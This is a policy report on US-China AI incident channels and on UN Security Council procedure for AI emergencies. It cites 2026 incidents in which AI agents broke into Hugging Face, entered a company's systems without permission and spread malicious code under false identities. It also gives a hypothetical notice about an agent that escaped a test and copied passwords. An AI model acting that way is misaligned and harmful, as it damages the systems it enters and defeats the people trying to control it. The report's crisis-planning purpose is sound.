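| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Trump applies the term to AI in general, so the two sides probably differ only in wording. In an emergency, though, an official who did not want to report the failure of an ordinary AI system could argue that the system was not super intelligence.

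A larger problem is that nobody has said publicly what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

The Chinese text also commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel and would matter most if an AI failure involved a weapon or caused armed forces to move. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

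### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models, and that their leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange or said who would staff the alert channel, which incidents it would cover or what should follow an alert.

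Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American limits on AI chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. However, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

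The leaders did discuss AI in November, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange. But English-language news reports up to early December do not describe a separate meeting of officials or a working channel. Officials may have met privately, and governments sometimes test such links before announcing them. Until either government confirms that the channel exists, it would be unwise for emergency plans to rely on it. The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

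### Who should answer

After the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out a provisional design for a hotline in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They found that existing lines between Washington and Beijing are too slow and lack people who understand AI. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice of a call. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two days, so a call requested when it began would have connected at about the time it ended.

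Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has working relationships with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about weapons with Moscow. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could lead with help from the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead alone.

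In an emergency, the Cyberspace Administration would probably be a better lead agency for China than the foreign ministry. It has technical staff and is close to the top leadership, while the foreign ministry would have to find someone who could explain the message. Whichever agencies lead, each government should have an official and an engineer on duty at all hours, the official to confirm receipt and wake a minister, and the engineer to read the technical details.

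Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a broader arrangement, a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, while existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Regular meetings would let the people on duty get to know each other, though the channel should be able to open before every group has started work.

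### Which incidents should qualify

For this purpose, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly. The channel would cover dangers both countries share, such as loss of control, theft by a third party, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accidental harm across borders. Other channels would handle attacks that investigators have attributed to a state.

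Excluding incidents caused by a state makes sense, because neither government would use a technical line to confess to an attack, and accusations would soon spoil the line for other purposes. But in the first hours nobody may know whether a state is responsible, so the rule should exclude only incidents already attributed to a state and let either government send a notice while the cause is unknown.

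The requirement for a large-scale response may also be too strict. The Hugging Face attack might not have met it. An agent quietly copying passwords at a Chinese port would not meet it either, although Beijing could easily mistake the copying for preparation for war. The American proposal in September covers threats to national security, which would leave each government to judge what counts as one.

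A short list of facts would work better. For example, each government could send a notice whenever:

- an AI agent from its territory has entered systems in the other country without permission
- someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model
- a developer has lost control of a model and cannot account for every copy

Officials could check most of these without first agreeing how severe the incident was.

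### What the first message should contain

The channel should carry factual, technical information, according to Elmgren and Koh, and leave attribution and intelligence to others. They suggest building a standard form from existing ones, including the OECD's questions for describing AI incidents. Suppose an American company's agent has escaped from a test and entered systems in both countries. The first message might read:

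> **AI incident notice 1: urgent**
>
> Sent 14:20 UTC, 3 March 2027, by the duty officer, Washington, to the duty officer, Beijing.
>
> 1. At about 06:00 UTC today, an AI agent left a test at an American company. It has entered computers at a hospital group in Ohio and a port operator in Ningbo.
> 2. No US government agency is operating the agent. We have found no sign so far that any person told it to enter these systems.
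> 3. The agent's records show that it copied staff passwords in Ningbo. We have not seen it change or delete anything there, but our information is incomplete.
> 4. The company has shut down every copy it controls. At least one other copy may be running on rented servers in a third country.
> 5. We attach the network addresses and accounts the agent used, with the times of its connections to Ningbo. Please compare them with the port's records.
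> 6. We suggest that you block these addresses, disconnect the affected computers from the network and preserve their logs.
> 7. US forces have not changed their readiness because of this incident.
> 8. Please confirm receipt by 14:35 and tell us by 16:20 whether you have seen the agent anywhere else. Our engineer is available now on the technical line. We will send the next notice by 18:20.
>
> Authentication: today's code from the sealed list. Our embassy in Beijing will confirm this notice in person.

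Items 3 and 5 do the most to make the message believable, because the port can check them within minutes. They also reveal little, since the port's own records should already contain the connections. The message leaves out how the agent escaped and what else it can do. The sender admits what it does not know, so that a later correction will be less likely to make the original message look like a lie. Washington could include item 7 only if it were true and the armed forces had agreed to tell the duty officer about any change.

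### Authentication, reply times and follow-up

Elmgren and Koh do not say how the receiver would know that a message was genuine. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because an AI system can imitate a minister's voice, and an agent inside a government's network might be able to read or send messages. The channel therefore needs equipment separate from ordinary government email. Diplomats should deliver the codes by hand, and the receiver should be able to confirm any message by a second route. Confirmation by the embassy could take an hour, so officials should start with steps that do no harm if the message is false, such as checking the port's records.

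The two governments also need to agree on reply times. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable limit for confirming receipt, because the duty officer does not have to decide anything. A technical answer could follow within two hours, even if it is only confirmation that the search has begun. After that, the sender should give updates at fixed times, even when there is no news, because an unexpected silence could look like deception.

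Once both sides have contained the agent, each should send a closing notice listing the steps it took. They should discuss causes and compensation in the later review that Godek and Elmgren propose, because arguing about blame during the incident could stop them from sharing technical information.

### What the Cold War arrangements got right

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President Kennedy took about 12 hours to get through. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. The designers preferred writing because it gives leaders time to think and avoids misheard words. Each side wrote in its own language, embassies delivered the coding tapes, and operators tested the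 link every hour.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Moscow could see the aircraft and might have misunderstood their purpose without the message. An AI notice would have to explain a government's visible actions in the same way.

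The link did not oblige either side to send messages. A September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It also required the side whose weapon was involved to try to make it harmless. An AI agreement could copy the word "unexplained", which allows a government to give warning before it knows the cause.

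The 1971 agreement also shows the limits of such duties, because it left each government to judge whether an incident created a risk of war, and embarrassment could easily affect that judgement. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, which then falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter several days later, after newspapers had reported the error.

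Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to be voluntary, which would make it easier to agree on. The Cold War governments also built the link first and added duties eight years later, but AI is moving too fast for the United States and China to wait that long. They could start with a voluntary channel and agree now on a date to discuss making some notices compulsory.

### The calls China did not answer

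China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998, but it has a poor record. American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to Elmgren and Koh. Calls again went unanswered after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged American plane landed on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

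The military link also failed in 2023. On 4 February, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China refused, and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere. Elmgren and Koh note that China had not formally suspended the link. China had also left the link unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and cancelled several other military talks in protest.

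Those talks included meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Godek and Elmgren use as a model for their AI dialogue. They argue that narrow, regular talks can last when both sides see a practical benefit. The maritime meetings resumed in 2024, but only after a gap of well over a year. If an AI emergency had occurred during that gap, the two sides would have been out of practice.

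Chinese officials may not have answered because whoever picks up the telephone has to say something, which is risky when their leaders have not yet decided on a position. They may also have stayed silent to show anger. A telephone call is a poor way to deliver a warning because nothing gets through if nobody answers. A government can read a written notice without replying to it, so Chinese engineers could block the addresses while diplomats stayed silent. The AI channel should therefore use written messages first and calls only for follow-up.

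### Whether anyone would use the channel

Authority over AI is divided in both countries, so a warning could stall while officials decided who should send or handle it. Naming a duty office solves part of this problem, because its staff would need permission for only one thing, which is to pass on facts from an agreed list. The president on one side and the party leadership on the other would have to give that permission by standing order, since lower officials are unlikely to take the risk on their own.

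A government also cannot pass on what its companies have not reported. Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue against waiting for it to mature. They are right, because building the channel requires few resources and would expose the gaps in reporting. In July, however, even a perfect channel to Beijing would not have helped the US government until OpenAI worked out what its agents had done.

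Distrust is a harder problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, as summarised by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China would not accept rules on risk that the United States had defined alone. The two governments would therefore have to write the definitions together, even if this made them less precise at first.

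Some American officials might worry that China would demand concessions for joining the channel or staying in it. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side gains from using the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents. Xi has warned about "technological loss of control", which is a sign that the fear is shared. But most of the escapes that have become public involved American models, so at first the United States might send most of the warnings. American critics could call that one-sided, but Americans also use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, and the US government would want to hear quickly if a Chinese developer found a dangerous flaw in one.

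Regular testing is the best protection against disuse. Hourly tests kept the Moscow link ready, and an AI channel could carry a test message every day and a practice incident every few months. Staff would then know within a day if the other side had stopped answering, instead of finding out during an emergency. A government could still go silent during a dispute over Taiwan, so each side also needs a fallback. If nobody confirms receipt within 15 minutes, the sender should try the embassy and the military line. If those fail, it can publish the addresses to block, so that Chinese network operators can act on them anyway. Ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow during the Cuban missile crisis, so on 28 October 1962 Khrushchev similarly had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to remove the missiles.

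## How an AI emergency would reach the UN Security Council

A government whose warnings go unanswered, or whose hospitals are under attack by another country's AI system, can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council is the only international body that can order states to act in such a case. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an order, and the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese. It is therefore much easier to get the Council to discuss an AI emergency than to get a decision from it.

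### Asking for a meeting

The *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946) require the Council's president to call a meeting whenever a Council member asks for one. The presidency passes to a different member each month.

A country outside the Council can write to it under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, which lets any UN member raise a dispute, or a situation that might lead to friction between states. Australia could have done this in 2026 after an OpenAI agent got into its health database. Formally, the Council's president must then call a meeting, but in practice the country usually needs a Council member to press for one.

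The Secretary-General can also bring an AI emergency to the Council under Article 99, without waiting for a state to complain, if in the Secretary-General's opinion it may threaten international peace. This would help if the victims were afraid of offending a powerful government, or if the danger came to light inside the UN. Secretaries-General have seldom invoked the article by name. António Guterres did so over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and the Council met two days later, but the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed.

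The Council's response time varies widely. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, describes two cases that states presented as cyberattacks. Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020 about an attack the previous October on its government, courts and media. Members discussed it in private on 5 March, more than four months after the attack. Lebanon wrote on 19 September 2024, after thousands of pagers and other devices had exploded over the previous two days, and the Council held a public meeting the next day. The explosions had killed people, and Lebanon, unlike Georgia, had asked for an emergency meeting.

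Even Lebanon's pace could be too slow for a software incident, since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted only about two days. Most governments that write to the Council about cyberattacks do not ask it to meet. A state that wants an emergency meeting on AI should ask for one in the first line of its letter.

### Getting onto the agenda

Members begin a formal meeting by adopting an agenda, usually without objection. If a member objects, the Council votes, and the meeting goes ahead only if at least nine of the 15 members vote in favour.

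One vote can decide whether the Security Council hears a briefing. In March 2018, Russia objected to a briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief. The agenda needed nine votes but got eight, with four against and three abstentions, so the meeting did not go ahead. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer highlights question* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) also describes a 2018 meeting on Myanmar that China and Russia opposed. That agenda got the required nine votes, and the Council heard the briefing.

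A state can make an objection less likely by raising an issue under an item already on the Council's list. Lebanon's case came up under a long-standing item on the Middle East. The Council has held its formal AI meetings under a general item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which could also cover an AI emergency.

### Inviting an expert

Outsiders can address the Council only by invitation. The Council must invite a state that is a party to a dispute it is considering, and may invite a state whose interests are especially affected, but neither can vote. It can invite experts under rule 39, which covers UN officials and other people "whom it considers competent for the purpose".

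These invitations rarely cause trouble, but members can put them to a vote. In October 2020 Russia, which held the presidency, wanted the Council to hear José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, about Syria. Six Western members objected that Bustani had left the organisation many years before it began work on Syria's weapons. Three members voted for the invitation, six voted against and six abstained, so Bustani could not speak. The Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's statement as part of Russia's own. A member can therefore get an expert's words into the record by reading them out, although nobody can question the expert.

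In an AI emergency, the best-informed witness would probably be an engineer from the company whose model caused it, and Council members would have good reason to doubt that person's independence. They might also suspect a scientist from a national AI institute of speaking for a government. A UN official would be the hardest witness to refuse, because rule 39 mentions UN staff and the Council hears from them regularly.

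### Public and private meetings

The Council has several ways to meet, and the choice affects what people are willing to say.

| Format | Who takes part | Public? | Best use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open meeting | Council members, with invited states and experts | Yes, with a published record | Putting the facts and each government's position on record |
| Closed consultations | Council members and UN officials | No | A first discussion, which any member can start under "any other business" |
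| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and officials from the states concerned | No | Letting the affected country question the country the system came from |
| Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting that one or more members host | Anyone the hosts invite, including companies | Either | Questioning engineers in detail |

Closed meetings are better suited to discussing technical details that could help other attackers. In October 2021 Kenya, then a Council member, held a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech with Facebook, TikTok and Twitter. Security Council Report found that the companies seemed to speak more candidly than they would have in public. In an AI emergency, the Council could hear in private about a weakness that hadn't been fixed, then hold an open meeting the same day. If it met only in private, countries outside the Council would have to rely on leaks.

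### Nine votes and the veto

Procedural decisions, such as adopting an agenda or inviting an expert, need nine votes, and no member can veto them. All other decisions need nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although the Charter's wording seems to require all five to vote in favour.

Suppose again that an American company's agents are spreading through hospitals in Kenya and Brazil, neither of which is on the Council. Kenya writes to the Council's president under Article 35. The United States says its own authorities are handling the matter and opposes any role for the Council.

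| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI to brief the Council | 9 | 2, including the United States | 4 | Passes, because there is no veto on procedure |
| The same invitation, with one supporter fewer | 8 | 2 | 5 | Fails |
| Order the United States to have the model shut down | 14 | 1, the United States | 0 | Fails, because of the veto |
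| The same order, if the United States decides not to block it | 9 | 0 | 6, including the United States | Passes |

The Council would therefore probably hear Kenya's case but not issue the order it wants. At the Council's AI meeting in September 2026, the American representative said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua. Russia might welcome the Americans' embarrassment and still not want a precedent for orders of this kind, and China has its own developers to consider.

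One exception in the Charter could help Kenya. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. If the United States counted as a party, nine other members could recommend that it suspend the model. But the United States could reply that there was no dispute, only an accident it was already dealing with. The Council has rarely enforced this rule against a permanent member, so Kenya should not count on it.

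The Security Council is much more likely to act if the country where the incident began wants help. If an incident began in the United States, copies of the agents might be running on rented servers in 20 other countries, where the US government has no authority to shut them down. It could propose a resolution requiring every state to find and disconnect them. No other international procedure could impose that duty in a day. The United States would also be the permanent member with the most obvious reason to veto action on the incident, and in this case it would be seeking votes for the resolution.

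### What the Council can do after a briefing

Often the Council does nothing after a briefing except publish the record. If members want to go further, they have several options.

| Measure | What it could mean in an AI emergency | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the Council's president or to the press | Urging governments to share technical warnings | No objection from any of the 15 members |
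| Investigation (Article 34) | Sending experts to find out where the agents came from | Nine votes and no veto |
| Recommendation (Chapter VI) | Advising a government to suspend a model | Nine votes and no veto, with parties to a dispute abstaining |
| Provisional measures (Article 40) | Calling for a temporary shutdown without deciding who is to blame | Nine votes and no veto |
| Sanctions (Article 41) | Requiring all states to block a network or stop dealing with a company | A finding under Article 39, nine votes and no veto |
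| Force (Article 42) | Authorising states to disable a data centre | The same, if the Council considers sanctions inadequate |

A statement is the weakest of these measures but can be harder to get than a resolution, because any member can block it, including the ten elected ones. A resolution can pass with six members against or abstaining, as long as no permanent member votes against it.

Article 40, which lets the Council call for provisional measures, is probably the most useful in the first days. These measures do not affect anyone's legal rights or claims, so a government could agree to a temporary shutdown without admitting that its company was at fault. The Council must also take account of a refusal to comply, which could strengthen the case for sanctions later.

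Before the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, it must decide under Article 39 that the situation is a "threat to the peace", or that someone has already broken the peace or committed aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that legal scholars have cited this wording as support for measures against digital networks. Each state would have to use its own laws to make data centres and network operators comply. Many countries have no such law for AI, so even a unanimous resolution could take weeks to have its full effect.

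Force is the measure the Council is least likely to authorise. A permanent member would veto an attack on a rogue model in its own data centre. The Council might authorise an attack on a data centre in a weaker country whose government had lost control of its territory, but cutting the power or the cables would usually be easier.

### An AI system with no state behind it

The Charter does not require a threat to the peace to come from a state or to be intentional. The Council decides on political grounds whether a threat exists, and it has considerable freedom in doing so. It has already used that freedom to treat a disease and weapons in private hands as threats to the peace.

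On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was "a threat to international peace and security", although no government had caused the epidemic. The Council was concerned that the disease was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries, two of which had recently come through civil wars, and could lead to unrest. The comparison with AI is strong because a runaway system that shut down hospitals, banks and power supplies in several countries could also undermine their stability and lead to unrest.

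However, resolution 2177 imposed no sanctions. It mainly asked governments to send help and lift travel restrictions, and no permanent member had a reason to object. An AI resolution might have to tell a permanent member to act against one of its own companies. Disagreements between permanent members can delay the Council, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council did not adopt its first resolution on the pandemic, resolution 2532, until 1 July 2020, 112 days after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the WHO. The resolution also used weaker language than resolution 2177, saying that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace.

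In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, the Council treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace without waiting for a particular attack. Under Chapter VII, it required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep such weapons from non-state actors, meaning people and groups that do not act for a government. States must also secure related materials and control their export. A committee of Council members tracks what each state has done.

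Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI. If a terrorist group used a model to design a biological weapon, the country where the group was working would have a duty under the resolution to stop it, whatever tools the group had used. But the resolution does not require anyone to guard the weights of a dangerous model. In September 2025 Morocco suggested an approach similar to resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups. Such a resolution could oblige every state to have a law for shutting down a stolen or runaway model, since the lack of one might delay an emergency order.

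A measure like Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, would suit a period of calm better than an emergency. Resolution 1540 took months to negotiate, and some governments complained that 15 countries were making law for all the others. It also concerns what people do with weapons, so it is a weaker precedent for an AI system that nobody is directing. Resolution 2177, which declared the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security, is a better precedent for that case.

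Together, the two resolutions give the Council enough legal room to treat an AI system with no state behind it as a threat to the peace, but there is no agreement on when it should. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists the undeveloped use of Article 39 for AI among five gaps in the Council's readiness. The Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt, would almost certainly not have qualified as a threat to the peace. The case would be much stronger if a loss of control closed hospitals in several countries, or if one nuclear-armed state mistook it for an attack by another.

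### Going to the General Assembly after a veto

If a permanent member vetoes a resolution, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days to discuss the veto. It did so on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia blocked a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. This debate cannot override the veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Ten working days would also be far too long to wait in most AI emergencies.

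An emergency special session is quicker. The Assembly created this procedure in November 1950, during the Korean War, in a resolution called "Uniting for Peace". When a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call the Assembly into session within 24 hours. The Council's decision to call the session is procedural, so the country that cast the veto cannot block it.

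This happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Russia vetoes a Council resolution condemning the invasion |
| 27 February | The Council votes 11 to 1, with three abstentions, to call an emergency session; Russia's vote against has no effect |
| 28 February | The Assembly meets |
| 2 March | The Assembly demands that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions |

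The Assembly acted within five days of the veto, but Russian troops stayed in Ukraine, because the Assembly can only make recommendations. Recommendations on peace and security need the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so if 40 of the 193 members abstained and all the others voted, 102 votes in favor would be enough.

A General Assembly recommendation might achieve more in an AI emergency than it did in Ukraine. The Assembly could not make the United States switch off a model, but it could advise other countries to block the agents' network addresses, disconnect infected machines and stop using the developer's products. Those governments could do this within their own borders without American consent. The prospect of losing customers in many countries at once might also persuade the developer to switch off the model sooner than a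 resolution would persuade the US government to act.

### What a useful briefing contains

The best model for an emergency briefing comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its head, Rafael Grossi, first briefed the Council on the war in Ukraine on 4 March 2022, the day Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and returned three times that year. In his fifth briefing, on 30 May 2023, he gave a short account that a non-specialist could follow and made a specific request. The middle column below comes from the IAEA text of that statement.

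| Part of the briefing | What Grossi told the Council | What an AI briefer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | The agency had kept staff at the plant since September 2022 | Engineers who had seen the developer's logs and the victims' networks |
| What had happened | The plant had lost all outside power seven times, most recently a week earlier | Which systems the agents had entered, in which countries, and how many copies were still running |
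| How close disaster was | Diesel generators were the last defence against an accident | Which safeguards still worked and how long they might hold |
| What should happen now | Five principles, including no attacks from or against the plant and no heavy weapons there | A few actions with names and deadlines, such as shutting down one model and keeping its logs |
| How the Council would know | Staff at the plant would watch for violations, and Grossi would report them publicly | A date for the next briefing and someone able to check compliance |

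Grossi said that the plant was under Russian control but did not say who was shelling it. This made it easier for both governments to keep talking to the agency. Someone briefing the Council on an AI emergency should describe what the system is doing and assign blame only once the evidence is good. The briefer should also list what nobody knows yet, as in a warning to a rival government.

The briefing had modest results. The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles* records that many members praised the agency and supported its proposals. Russia said the proposals matched what it was already doing and blamed Ukraine for the danger. Ukraine said the proposals were not enough unless Russian forces left the plant. The Council adopted no resolution that day. But a week later, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement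 to the Board of Governors*, Grossi called the principles "a step in the right direction".

The danger remains. APA's *Grossi* (2026) reports that the plant lost all outside power again in November 2026. A good briefing gives governments the same facts and makes some kinds of denial harder, but it cannot make a country at war give up a position.

### Who could brief the Council on AI

Grossi could speak with authority because the agency has inspectors, a mandate from its member states, and the ability to report directly to the Council. Its statute requires it to notify the Council of questions that fall within the Council's responsibilities, and its board must report countries that break their nuclear safeguards agreements. Even so, the agency had to negotiate with both Ukraine and Russia before it could send people to Zaporizhzhia, and its staff had to cross the front line to get there.

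No international AI body has inspectors. The UN's scientific panel has a mandate from member states, but it excludes military AI and doesn't let the panel demand evidence. National AI institutes and the European Commission can learn more from developers, but they work for their own governments or for the EU. None of these bodies has a right to report to the Council, so their experts would need an invitation under rule 39, which Council members could vote down.

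Without an independent briefer, the Council would have to rely on governments' own accounts, which can be unreliable. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Council with intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes that turned out to be largely wrong. UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the time and could tell the Council that they had not found such weapons, but there would be no such inspectors in an AI emergency.

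An AI agency with inspectors would need a treaty, which could take years. A new Council committee would need agreement among the permanent members, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation says is currently lacking. Security Council Report proposes an easier option: an informal group of experts from Council members' missions that could meet after a serious incident. One or two members could start it without a vote, as Britain did in 2009 with a group on the protection of civilians. The group would learn the subject before an emergency, but it would have no evidence of its own.

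The Secretary-General could fill some of the gap without new powers. The UN's technology office could keep a list of engineers from several countries, including China and the United States, who had agreed to help at short notice. In an emergency, they would examine whatever evidence the victims could provide. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could hand over its own network records without asking the developer or the American government. A UN official would then present the findings to the Council, so members would not have to fight over inviting an outsider to brief them.

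The engineers could show what the agents had done in Kenya, and perhaps which addresses to block. They would need the developer's logs to tell how many copies were running elsewhere and whether the developer had really shut them down, and only the developer or its government could provide those logs.

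## What the Security Council has done about AI since 2023

The Security Council discussed AI at least six times between July 2023 and November 2026, counting one informal dialogue. None of these meetings is known to have ended in a resolution, a statement or a new mandate on AI. The briefing of 23 September 2026 came closest to an emergency session, because recent accidents had prompted it and the heads of the companies involved took part.

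### Six meetings

| Date | Who convened it | Who briefed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Yejin Choi of Stanford | AI and international peace and security |
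| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue under France's presidency | Closed meeting | Using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Debate under Latvia's presidency | Guterres | AI, drones and other technology in war |

At the first meeting, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council Meets For The First Time* (2023), China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. According to the United Nations text of his speech, Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and even existential risks. He also welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI, with the International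 Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Three years later, the UN has a scientific panel on AI but no AI body with inspectors.

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the 2024 meeting, which covered similar topics, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. In 2025 the briefers were more specific. Bengio said AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He asked for international "red lines" and for technology that would let rival countries check each other's compliance. Choi was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and asked for smaller models and shared public computing.

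Council members have also hosted informal meetings. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised the other in April 2025.

Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each called its formal meeting on AI during its own month as Council president. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the South Korean debate as a "signature event". Presidents like to hold these events, which bring in ministers and sometimes heads of state. AI has therefore mostly come up because a president chose the topic rather than in response to an incident. The Council held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, 51 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but it was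 about how AI could help diplomats.

### Why France called the September meeting

On 14 September, a French diplomat announced the meeting, though France had not yet set a date for it. AFP's *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026) quotes the diplomat calling AI an "existential threat" to world security. Leaders of large AI companies had recently asked for regulation to slow development. On the same day as the announcement, President Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

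Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, chaired the meeting and later explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent. His main reason was two sets of accidents that summer, which happened despite the companies' promises to make their models more secure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Barrot calls a Franco-American platform. Versions of Anthropic's Claude also got into a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code using false identities. France judged these accidents serious enough for the Council. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

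Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October, after the meeting, support that last remark. Barrot is less reliable on OpenAI's agents. He writes that they broke in to steal the answers to their test, still repeating OpenAI's first explanation, which outside researchers had corrected in August.

France also had to justify discussing accidents at private companies in the Council, whose job is international peace. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to access cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is a sound argument for discussing misuse, since the Council has long dealt with weapons in these fields. It fits the July incident less well, because nobody was trying to misuse OpenAI's agents.

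### What the four briefers asked for

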